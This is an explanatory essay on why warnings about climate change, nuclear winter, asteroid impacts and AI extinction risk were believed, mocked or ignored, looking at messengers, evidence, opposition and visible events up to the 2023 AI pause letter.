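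Two other explanations for climate denial compete with the one that blames Gore. One is organized opposition. The literature review *Climate change denial & skepticism* traces denial to conservative organizations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century, long before Gore was famous. The other is presentation. A reply in the Breakthrough Institute's *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?* argues that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who can't speak without caveats.

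The other explanation is that people disliked the proposed solutions. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) had people read a scientific statement about rising temperatures paired with a policy response. When the policy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed with the statement. When it was a free-market policy, 55% did. The statement was the same in both cases, so Republicans seem to have rejected the science because they disliked the regulation it would justify. A warning about AI that comes with a demand for a worldwide halt could meet the same reaction, whoever delivers it.

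Prominent Democrats, including Gore, probably made some Republicans more skeptical, but the evidence can't show how much of that was due to Gore, and Republican skepticism grew fastest after his film had left theaters. Democrats still disagree about how to respond. Inside Climate News' *Are 'Climate Hushers' Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that a Democratic think tank suggested, in effect, that the party talk less about climate and more about the cost of living, and that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told colleagues to ignore such advice. Silence might calm a backlash, but voters are unlikely to prioritize a problem they hear nothing about.

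### Emails, air travel and advocacy

In November 2009, weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand stolen emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was describing how he had handled tree-ring data that no longer matched measured temperatures, but skeptics presented the phrase as a confession of fraud. Several inquiries cleared the scientists of falsifying data, although one criticized them for not being open enough.

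*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared national surveys from late 2008 and the weeks after the Climategate emails leaked. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. Trust in scientists as a source of information about it also fell, though about three-quarters of the public still trusted them. The loss of trust was mainly among people with strongly individualistic values or conservative politics.

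The emails probably didn't cause most of this. Pew had already recorded a steep drop in belief in October, a month before the leak, and unemployment was at its highest in a quarter of a century. People who had followed the story told Leiserowitz's team that it had made them trust scientists less, but people who already doubted the science could easily have said the same. The emails most likely gave skeptics a reason for a distrust they already felt and did little to reduce everyone else's trust in the scientists.

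Gore also faced a simpler charge, hypocrisy. In 2007 a Tennessee think tank reported that his house used about 20 times as much electricity as the average American home. His office replied that he paid extra for renewable power and bought carbon offsets. His electricity use could be evidence of whether he believes his own warnings, but not of how carbon dioxide traps heat.

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) ran two large online surveys in which people read about a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy. The details about the researcher's own energy use or air travel varied. A large carbon footprint made the researcher less credible and made readers less inclined to follow the advice. In a 2019 study, the same team found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the speaker was promoting, but that the effect was much smaller if the speaker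 had since cut back.

That could be a fair inference, because behavior that contradicts a warning is evidence about how sincerely someone believes it. Listeners might also reasonably wonder whether AI executives who warn of extinction while building larger models mean what they say. The executives could answer that rivals would build the models anyway, but a climate scientist with a heated swimming pool doesn't have that excuse.

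Open advocacy seems to do less harm than scientists fear. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, ranging from reporting a finding to urging a particular policy. People rated him about as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants as when he stuck to the science. Only the post calling for more nuclear power plants clearly hurt his credibility. So the policy he chose mattered more than whether he campaigned for one. However, the study tested a single post by a stranger, so it can't show what happens to someone who campaigns for twenty years, as Hansen did.

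### Republicans who warn

If people reject climate warnings partly because of the messenger's party, Republicans should be better than Democrats at persuading Republicans. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) gave people misleading claims about climate change, followed by a correction from a Republican, a Democrat or a nonpartisan source. The correction from the Republican was the most persuasive.

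A Republican who accepts climate science is going against his party's position, so listeners can't put his statement down to partisanship. This explains his persuasiveness across party lines better than loyalty does, since loyalty can't explain why a Democrat would prefer him. It also fits the case of the criminal who argued for stronger courts. Republican listeners might also trust a fellow Republican more, and the experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributes.

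Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising*. For a month they ran online video advertisements aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina. In surveys of 1,600 people, the campaign produced an increase of several percentage points in Republicans' understanding that climate change is happening, is caused by humans and does harm.

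That is a good result for advertising, which often has no measurable effect. But the campaign did not test a version with Democratic speakers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the messengers and how much from people hearing the argument at all. A gain of a few points is also small compared with a gap of thirty or more.

Inglis's career explains why so few speakers are like him. He said publicly that climate change was real and proposed a carbon tax, then lost his party's 2010 primary by more than two to one. Other things counted against him, including his vote to bail out the banks. Still, what made him credible to an audience in Georgia had probably lost him votes at home, and other Republican politicians could see that.

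### Scientists who understated the danger

Scientists' worry about their credibility can also distort a warning before the public hears it. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with what later happened and concluded that scientists had underestimated at least some of the main effects, including sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. For example, the IPCC's 2007 report left the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster out of its main range for sea-level rise, because scientists didn't yet know how to model it. The omission was defensible and disclosed in the footnotes, but many readers saw only the range.

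Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to professional values. Scientists prize restraint, skepticism and a lack of emotion, so a dramatic result feels to them like a sign of error, and they demand more evidence for it than for a mild one. Hansen had similarly complained in 2007 that "scientific reticence" was keeping colleagues from saying in public how worried they were about the ice sheets.

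The same 2007 report also contains an overstatement, a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The claim came from a source that scientists had never properly reviewed, and the error made headlines around the world. Forecasts that turn out too mild rarely get that kind of attention, so scientists who have watched colleagues go through it have a reason to choose lower estimates.

Scientists were not always too cautious, however. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. After correcting for actual emissions, they found that 14 matched the observed warming. Scientists were accurate about global temperature, which they understood best, but too cautious about some of the least understood processes.

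An understated forecast can mislead the public as much as silence does, because people take it as the experts' best guess and discount anyone who sounds more worried. Hansen looked extreme in 1989 partly because his peers were being careful.

### How much trust scientists have left

Trust in scientists has survived decades of attacks. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found an average trust of 3.62 on a 1-to-5 scale. No country had low trust overall, and the United States was above average. Respondents again rated scientists higher on competence than on other qualities. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, but only 57% thought most were honest and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Roughly half wanted scientists more involved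 in making policy, and only a minority objected.

Trust in climate scientists is a little lower than trust in scientists in general, according to a companion study by Omid Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues (2025). Politics accounts for some of this, but its effect varies by country. In the United States and much of Western Europe, people on the right trust scientists less. In many other countries, political orientation makes no difference, and in some the left is less trusting. So conservatism doesn't automatically produce distrust of science, and the link seems to depend on how local politicians have treated the subject.

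### What depends on party conflict

Kahan himself emphasizes that most science never becomes a test of loyalty. Republicans and Democrats both take antibiotics, for example. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, he points out that people rely on far more science than anyone could check, and usually do this well by recognizing who knows what.

Kahan's favorite comparison is between two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses. American doctors began giving babies the hepatitis B vaccine in the 1990s, and most parents heard about it from a pediatrician. The vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, arrived in 2006, and its manufacturer campaigned for state laws requiring it for schoolgirls. Parents heard about it on the news, from politicians who were fighting over it, and it became controversial at once. The medical case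 for both vaccines was strong. Kahan concludes that the way an issue reaches people can decide whether they treat it as a question for experts or as a contest between sides.

Backlash against the other party's leaders and the extra persuasiveness of a Republican who breaks ranks both require a party line. There was none on climate in 1988, when Hansen's warning reached an audience without settled political views on the subject. We would need polls to tell whether there is one on AI now. Other findings would apply even to a subject with no politics. People would discount a doctor who smoked while telling them to quit, and researchers afraid of looking foolish would still tone down their forecasts.

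Recruiting partisan messengers early therefore risks making a cause partisan. A well-known conservative can reassure other conservatives about a cause that already sounds liberal. But if the public doesn't yet associate the cause with either party, any famous politician who takes it up, however well-meaning, may create that association.

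## What became of the warnings about nuclear winter and asteroid impact?

Climate scientists had some years to make their case before the American parties took sides, but the scientists who warned about nuclear winter did not. They published in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan was building up the nuclear arsenal and a large protest movement wanted to freeze it. Asteroid researchers had almost no opponents, but people laughed at them. The nuclear winter and asteroid researchers were both describing a catastrophe that nobody had ever seen, as people who warn about AI do.

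### How a war could darken the sky

Early studies of nuclear war dealt mainly with blast, fallout and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would also produce an enormous amount of smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures. Some of them had already studied how dust cools the ground during storms on Mars and after volcanic eruptions on Earth.

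They published the result in *Science* in December 1983 as *Nuclear winter*, a paper usually known as TTAPS after their initials. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, and the burning oil, plastic and wood give off black soot.
2. The heat carries some of the soot above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out.
3. Winds spread it around the hemisphere within a week or two.
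4. The soot absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere, so the ground becomes dark and cold and crops fail.

In the main scenario, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons of weapons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). Sunlight fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures to about −23°C within three weeks. A war with only 100 megatons, all aimed at cities, was nearly as bad. Howard Maccabee, a physician and critic of the theory, explained why in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). Most of the cooling came from burning cities, and TTAPS had assumed that the small war would hit half as many cities as the large one, but that each would contain twice as much fuel.

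Predictions of nuclear winter were very sensitive to the amount of smoke. The share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of soot is roughly *e*^(−τ), where τ, the *optical depth*, is proportional to the amount of soot overhead. If τ is 4, about 2% gets through. With a third as much soot, 26% does, and with a tenth as much, 67%. Modest disagreements about how cities burn could therefore lead scientists to predict anything from a cloudy summer to an ice age.

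### Sagan goes to the public first

Carl Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell University and probably the most famous scientist in America because of his television series *Cosmos*. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* cites the astrobiologist David Grinspoon as saying that Sagan contributed little to the nuclear winter calculations. But three of his co-authors worked at a NASA research center whose director was afraid of antagonizing the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections. Without a celebrity on the team, the paper might have come out later or not at all.

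In April 1983, the organizers of a public conference on nuclear winter hired a public relations firm, before about 100 scientists met behind closed doors that month to review the work. On October 30, almost eight weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*, Sagan (1983) described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement sent to more than 10 million Americans. The conference opened in Washington the next day. A box in the article suggested that readers write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, sees a "striking dissonance" between the size of the danger and that of the remedy.

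In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued that the world should cut its arsenals from tens of thousands of warheads to below the level at which nuclear winter became possible, which he put at 500 to 2,000. He also wrote there that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others, and his critics used that sentence against him for years.

### What other scientists objected to

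TTAPS was a one-dimensional model, so it calculated how temperature varied with height but not from place to place. It had no oceans, seasons or winds, and the smoke appeared everywhere at once. Real oceans hold a lot of heat and would warm nearby land, while gaps in the smoke would let sunlight through. Turco and his colleagues acknowledged many of these limits.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published results from a three-dimensional climate model that included oceans. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the global apocalyptic conclusions of the original nuclear winter theory now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". The cooling in their model was closer to a "nuclear fall", as Ossoff (2016) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Schneider said July temperatures in the middle of the United States might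 be a little above 10°C after a severe war. That would still ruin harvests, and Thompson and Schneider did not think the danger had gone away.

Turco, Toon, Sagan and colleagues replied in *Science* in 1990 with *Climate and Smoke*, which argued that the corrections made since 1983 had largely canceled out, so the predicted effects had changed little. In other models from the early 1990s, land cooled by 10 to 20°C. TTAPS had therefore exaggerated some things and probably understated others, which is normal for a first calculation. Sagan's talk of human extinction was the part other scientists had most reason to reject.

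### What people objected to about Sagan

Critics often attacked Sagan's manner. Lawrence Badash, a historian of science who wrote the main history of the controversy, notes that the columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called Sagan "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". Others complained that he strutted on television. Maccabee called him the "prophet of doom" of a publicity campaign, but also called the TTAPS study a brilliant tour de force.

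Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, was the most prominent opponent, and he debated Sagan before Congress. He made the serious scientific point that the atmosphere contains thousands of times more water than smoke and that rain would remove much of the soot. He also had a policy to protect, because he was promoting Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. That defense would be of little use if even a few hundred warheads could get through and cause a nuclear winter. Historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that supporters of the missile shield deliberately attacked Sagan first and then science in general. Some of those supporters founded a think tank, the George C. Marshall Institute, that later used similar methods against climate science.

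The harshest attack came from Russell Seitz, then a visiting scholar at Harvard. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, an essay for *The Wall Street Journal*, Seitz (1986) wrote that the theory had died of a "notorious lack of scientific integrity" and attributed that judgment to the journal *Nature*. According to the blog post *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), the words came from one climatologist, Kerry Emanuel, writing in *Nature*.

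Some of Seitz's charges would be good reasons to trust Sagan less. He reported that Sagan had quoted a passage, as if from a paper in *Science*, saying that almost any realistic nuclear war was likely to cause a mass extinction, and that the published paper did not contain it. He also said that Sagan had asked the scientists at the April meeting for comments and published only the favorable ones. Both charges concern how Sagan handled evidence, unlike his arrogance on television, which had no bearing on the effects of smoke. Seitz was hostile to Sagan, but George Rathjens, who chaired an arms control group and so was criticizing his own side, also called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember.

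In his essay, Seitz also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought TTAPS was atrocious science but despaired of correcting the record: "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" If Dyson was typical, fear for their reputations kept some scientists from criticizing the warning. Social pressure can therefore protect an exaggerated warning as well as silence people who believe in a danger, depending on which opinion is embarrassing among colleagues.

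People could also fairly suspect that Sagan, a longtime opponent of the arms race, would have warned of catastrophe whatever the calculations showed. But that suspicion did not apply to all the other researchers who did the calculations. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) counts eleven full studies by the early 1990s, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Most found smaller effects than TTAPS had, but the effects were still significant worldwide.

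### Kuwait and the Academy

In early 1991, retreating Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned on television that January that smoke from such fires could rise high enough to disrupt harvests across much of South Asia. The smoke blackened the sky over the Persian Gulf and cooled the region by several degrees, but little of it reached the upper atmosphere, and Asian farmers were unaffected. Sagan later admitted the mistake in a book.

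Carl Sagan publicly forecast a disaster from the Kuwait oil fires, despite real uncertainty, and was wrong. Listeners had reason to take his next warning less seriously, as with Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts about nanotechnology. But the fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because scattered oil wells don't merge into a firestorm like a burning city. Later evidence supported part of the theory. In 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires entered the stratosphere and rose from about 12 to 23 kilometers over two months as sunlight heated it, which is how the theory predicts soot will behave.

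In 1992 the members of the National Academy of Sciences voted not to elect Sagan. His opponents said his research was not important enough. The biologist Lynn Margulis, an Academy member and his former wife, blamed jealousy. Members did not have to give reasons, so nobody can say how much his work on nuclear winter counted against him. Harvard had denied him tenure in the 1960s, long before that work, which suggests that some colleagues already disliked his popular work. In 1994 the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal for explaining science to the public.

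Academics who saw this could reasonably conclude that fame as a popularizer would hurt their standing among their peers. But Sagan's fame was why Congress and the pope wanted to hear from him, so the public did not necessarily trust him less.

### What the public and governments took from it

In the fall of 1983, three weeks after the *Parade* article, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Yet Powell found that the public's expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling. Concerns such as unemployment seem to have shaped how people reacted to these images.

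Powell also draws on a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who analyzed a decade of surveys of American high school seniors. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics and more inclined to take part in it, while those who thought annihilation was likely were less interested. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so convincing more people that annihilation was likely would not necessarily have produced more activists.

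In a January 2023 survey of 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, respondents were more likely to remember the 1980s debates about nuclear winter than to know about recent research. The survey appears in *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023) from CSER, a University of Cambridge center that studies threats to humanity. No comparable poll from 1983 shows how many Americans believed the theory or whether Sagan's name made them more likely to.

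Governments took nuclear winter seriously enough to study it. Congress held several hearings and ordered the Defense Department to report on it. The department replied in 1985 that the findings only strengthened its existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. Nearly everyone thought nuclear winter supported what they already wanted. Reagan used it to justify the missile shield, Soviet officials used it to argue for their arms control proposals, and Maccabee thought it was a reason to build fallout shelters and more accurate weapons.

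*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theory of nuclear winter helped end the arms race. Statements by Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev give this some support. In 1985 Reagan told *The New York Times* that if one volcano in the 1800s could cause snow in July, a nuclear war might do far worse. In 1988 Gorbachev mentioned Sagan to Reagan as an influence, and in 2000 he said the research had been a great stimulus to act.

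Leaders often credit science for decisions they also made for other reasons. Robock, Xia and Mian suggest that nuclear winter theory helped motivate Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan had already used those words in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before Carl Sagan's *Parade* article on nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions.

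Interest in nuclear winter then collapsed, and scientists published hardly anything significant on it between 1994 and 2007. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical proposals, scientific uncertainty and the mixing of science with politics. They think this mixing gave officials an excuse to ignore the science. On their account, Sagan's reputation did some damage, but the theory would probably have lost its audience in the 1990s even if everyone had admired its spokesman.

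### Where the science stands

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. Climate models now represent oceans, sea ice and ozone in detail, so much of the disagreement is now about the fires. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war as an earlier study, using the same climate model, and found no nuclear winter because much less of their smoke rose into the stratosphere. Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, later found a larger cooling than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than in the earlier work.

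Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock to estimate how many people would starve. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, say that famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after a smaller war. After a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere, about 6 billion would die. These figures assume that enough soot reaches the stratosphere, and the largest also assumes that international trade stops.

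The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, finds the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke and in how societies would respond. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that scientists are still divided. Seitz was therefore wrong to call the theory a hoax, and Sagan sometimes overstated its certainty. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, write that the environmental effects of nuclear war have remained "only incidental" to policy. In recent years most of the research money has come from private groups, including Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz also became a leading funder of AI safety.

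### The giggle factor

The astronomer Clark Chapman estimates in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that an asteroid more than a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per century. A slightly larger one could threaten civilization. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and a year later a NASA workshop discussed how to find dangerous objects and destroy them. Its report never came out because the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish it.

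Scientists who raised the subject had trouble getting a hearing even from other scientists. In 1988 a conference on mass extinctions rejected a talk by Chapman and his colleague David Morrison on the modern danger of impacts, partly because the organizers feared that it would distort discussion of ancient ones. After an appeal, they got space for a poster. *Science* later declined to send their article out for review, but *Nature* published it in 1994.

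Astronomers called the public's reaction to asteroid warnings the "giggle factor". When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists and comedians made fun of him. The press already treated him as a joke, so despite his high office, his support made the subject easier to laugh at.

Congress asked NASA to study the problem, and in 1992 a committee led by Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey, named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. Its six telescopes would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and in 25 years they would find 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometer that cross the Earth's orbit.

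A second workshop that year, on how to stop an asteroid, went badly. Teller, who attended, wanted to practice by deflecting a real asteroid with a nuclear bomb. Some of the weapons scientists present had worked from a flawed analysis that exaggerated the danger from small objects, which mostly burn up in the atmosphere. The organizers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Many people concluded that weapons designers were looking for work after the Cold War. Sagan again opposed Teller. He accepted that asteroids were dangerous but feared that somebody could use the same technology to steer one toward the Earth.

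The obvious self-interest of some messengers therefore did harm in this case. Chapman thinks the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller were part of the reason NASA kept its distance. The agency printed only a few copies of the two reports and cut the money it had reportedly set aside for searches from $1.5 million to under $500,000. In a poll by the psychologist Paul Slovic around that time, only 25% of the public had heard of the danger. Respondents mostly respected the scientists' account of the facts but were wary of plans to act on it, especially military ones.

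### A comet, a false alarm and a meteor

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through backyard telescopes. According to Chapman's history, Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last fragment had hit, and a panel under Shoemaker proposed a ten-year search for about $60 million. By the time NASA delivered the plan in August 1995, the excitement had faded and a different party controlled the House. NASA recommended against paying for the search, and Congress held no hearings. In 1998 NASA was still spending less than $2 million a year on searches. Newsweek (2014) gives a simpler account, in which alarmed legislators responded to the impacts by funding Spaceguard.

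The next push came partly from a false alarm. On March 11, 1998, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. The warning made headlines worldwide before they withdrew it a day later. Two Hollywood films about impacts were due that summer. In May, members of both parties criticized NASA at a House hearing for neglecting the danger. The agency promised to roughly double its spending on the problem and in July announced an office for it. False alarms can damage the credibility of the people who raise them, but this one got more attention from Congress than years of correct estimates had.

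Two years later, American astronomers were still complaining about ridicule, which they called the "giggle factor," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. Meanwhile, astronomers kept searching, and by 2002 they had found more than 600 of the large objects, over half the estimated total. In testimony published by SpaceRef, Morrison told a House committee that this had cut the risk of an unforeseen catastrophe by more than half. NASA announced in 2011 that it had found over 90% of the large objects.

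On February 15, 2013, a rock about 20 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred thousand tons of TNT. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. No one had detected it beforehand. NASA's budget for finding and tracking near-Earth asteroids had already grown from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, and it reached about $40 million in 2014. The agency opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft, DART, into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. When astronomers in early 2025 gave another asteroid a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the press mostly reported it as ordinary science, and the astronomers ruled out an impact within weeks.

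### What ended the laughter

Better messengers don't explain much of this change. Chapman, Morrison and Shoemaker were credible scientists from the start, and they were still making the case years later. The examples of Quayle and Teller show that a badly chosen messenger could hurt the cause, but no one of greater standing came forward whose support could explain its success.

Visible events helped more. The comet made it easy to imagine an impact, and the Chelyabinsk meteor injured people on camera. But neither started the spending by itself. Congress did not pursue the 1995 plan, and the budget had grown fivefold before Chelyabinsk.

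The numbers mattered too, though less obviously. If an impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens once in 500,000 years, a person's chance of dying in one is 1 in 2 million per year, or about 1 in 30,000 over a 65-year life. Chapman and Morrison's 1994 estimate, which included smaller impacts, was about 1 in 20,000, roughly the same as an American's chance of dying in a plane crash. Comparisons like this let politicians mention asteroids without sounding like mystics. But scientists already had good estimates of how often impacts happen by 1990, when people were still laughing at the warnings.

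Counting the asteroids mattered more than estimating the odds of an impact. Astronomers could tell Congress how many large asteroids to expect, what it would cost to find them and how far the search had progressed, and each one they found and ruled out reduced the danger. The search was cheap, and nobody stood to lose much from it, whereas cutting nuclear arsenals by more than 90% would have overturned both superpowers' military strategy. These differences in expense and opposition probably explain more of the contrast between the two cases than Sagan's personality, although two cases aren't enough to separate the causes.

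AI risk has more in common with nuclear winter than with asteroids. Estimates of its probability rest on disputed reasoning rather than on counts like those of asteroids, the proposed remedies are expensive, and powerful companies and governments would lose from them. But AI systems can cause visible incidents short of catastrophe, while even a small nuclear winter could not be observed without a war.

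| | Nuclear winter | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | A celebrity astronomer known for opposing the arms race | Little-known astronomers, with some unhelpful support from Quayle and Teller |
| Evidence | Computer models that depend on uncertain fires and human choices | Craters, observed orbits and a list of objects that astronomers can complete |
| Opponents with interests at stake | Supporters of large arsenals and the missile shield | Almost none, apart from scientists competing for NASA's money |
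| Visible event | None, and the Kuwait fires seemed to count against it | The Jupiter comet in 1994 and Chelyabinsk in 2013 |
| Outcome | Wide attention, disputed influence on leaders, then neglect | Years of laughter, then a funded search and a successful deflection test |

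## How were AI warnings covered and mocked up to the summer of 2026?

Carl Sagan was famous before he warned about nuclear winter, and the asteroid researchers were professional astronomers, but the first people to warn that AI could end humanity mostly wrote for one another on the internet. For years few journalists covered them, and some of those who did focused on the strangest story they could find.

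### A mailing list and a basilisk

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky started SL4, an email list about the singularity, a hypothetical moment when AI begins to redesign itself and quickly surpasses humans. At the time he still hoped to bring this about, and the list's description mentioned "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". From 2006 he, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel held a yearly Singularity Summit. Émile Torres, one of the movement's harshest critics, tells this history in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit, and Thiel then gave Hassabis $1.85 million to start DeepMind.

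People who went on to build advanced AI were listening to Yudkowsky long before most journalists were. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever humans can). Altman was partly teasing him for helping to start a race that Yudkowsky had come to fear. Technology founders seem to have minded Yudkowsky's oddness less than editors did.

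In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a powerful future AI might have a reason to torture anyone who had imagined it but not helped to build it. Reading the argument would then put a person in danger, so it became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a glance. Most commenters rejected it, according to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, because such an AI would have no real reason to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the site for five years. He later said he had never believed the argument and was angry that someone who did believe it had posted it.

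Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk on LessWrong made the story famous. In 2014 *Slate* called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time", and in 2025 Felton, in *Roko's Basilisk*, still described it to IFLScience readers as something "banned" that they might regret reading about. Reports of panicked users were mostly exaggerated. The basilisk has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction, and the LessWrong community did not accept it. Criticism of the ban is fairer, because the ban raises a question about Yudkowsky's judgment.

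### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history", according to a University of Nottingham blog. Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* that year, and Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

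The most quoted reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview with him, introduces Musk and Hawking as people who don't know the technology of the time well. That description was fair to both men, but it did not fit Russell, who had signed the same warning as Hawking.

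Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". According to the LessWrong post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he reasoned that people might one day die of pollution on a crowded Mars, but that working on the problem now wouldn't be productive, and that AI that surpassed humans might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He repeated the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, adding that "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" At a conference in March 2016, he applied it to "killer robots" while warning that robots would take people's jobs, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

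Ng's joke contained an argument, but most people who repeated it left out the reasoning, without which it only makes the worry sound silly. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's timeline also looks less plausible now. Obsolete reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says people in AI long expected AGI to be many decades away and now mostly expect it within a few years to 20 years.

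In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI after an online vote. The award is named after English workers who smashed machines in the 19th century. The think tank singled out Hawking and Musk, even though Musk had co-founded OpenAI, an AI lab, a month earlier.

Serious newspapers covered the subject despite the jokes. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for uses such as healthcare.

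### The spring of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark leads, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Critics pointed out that Musk's foundation had supplied 3.5 million of the 4 million euros the institute received in 2021. Musk announced his own AI company that July, so some suspicion of his motives was reasonable.

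Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. On March 29 he wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt that governments should enforce, even by bombing rule-breaking data centers. Opponents described this as a call for violence, though he was proposing that states enforce a treaty, not that individuals attack anyone. He also accepted some risk of nuclear war, which alarmed even many readers who worried about AI.

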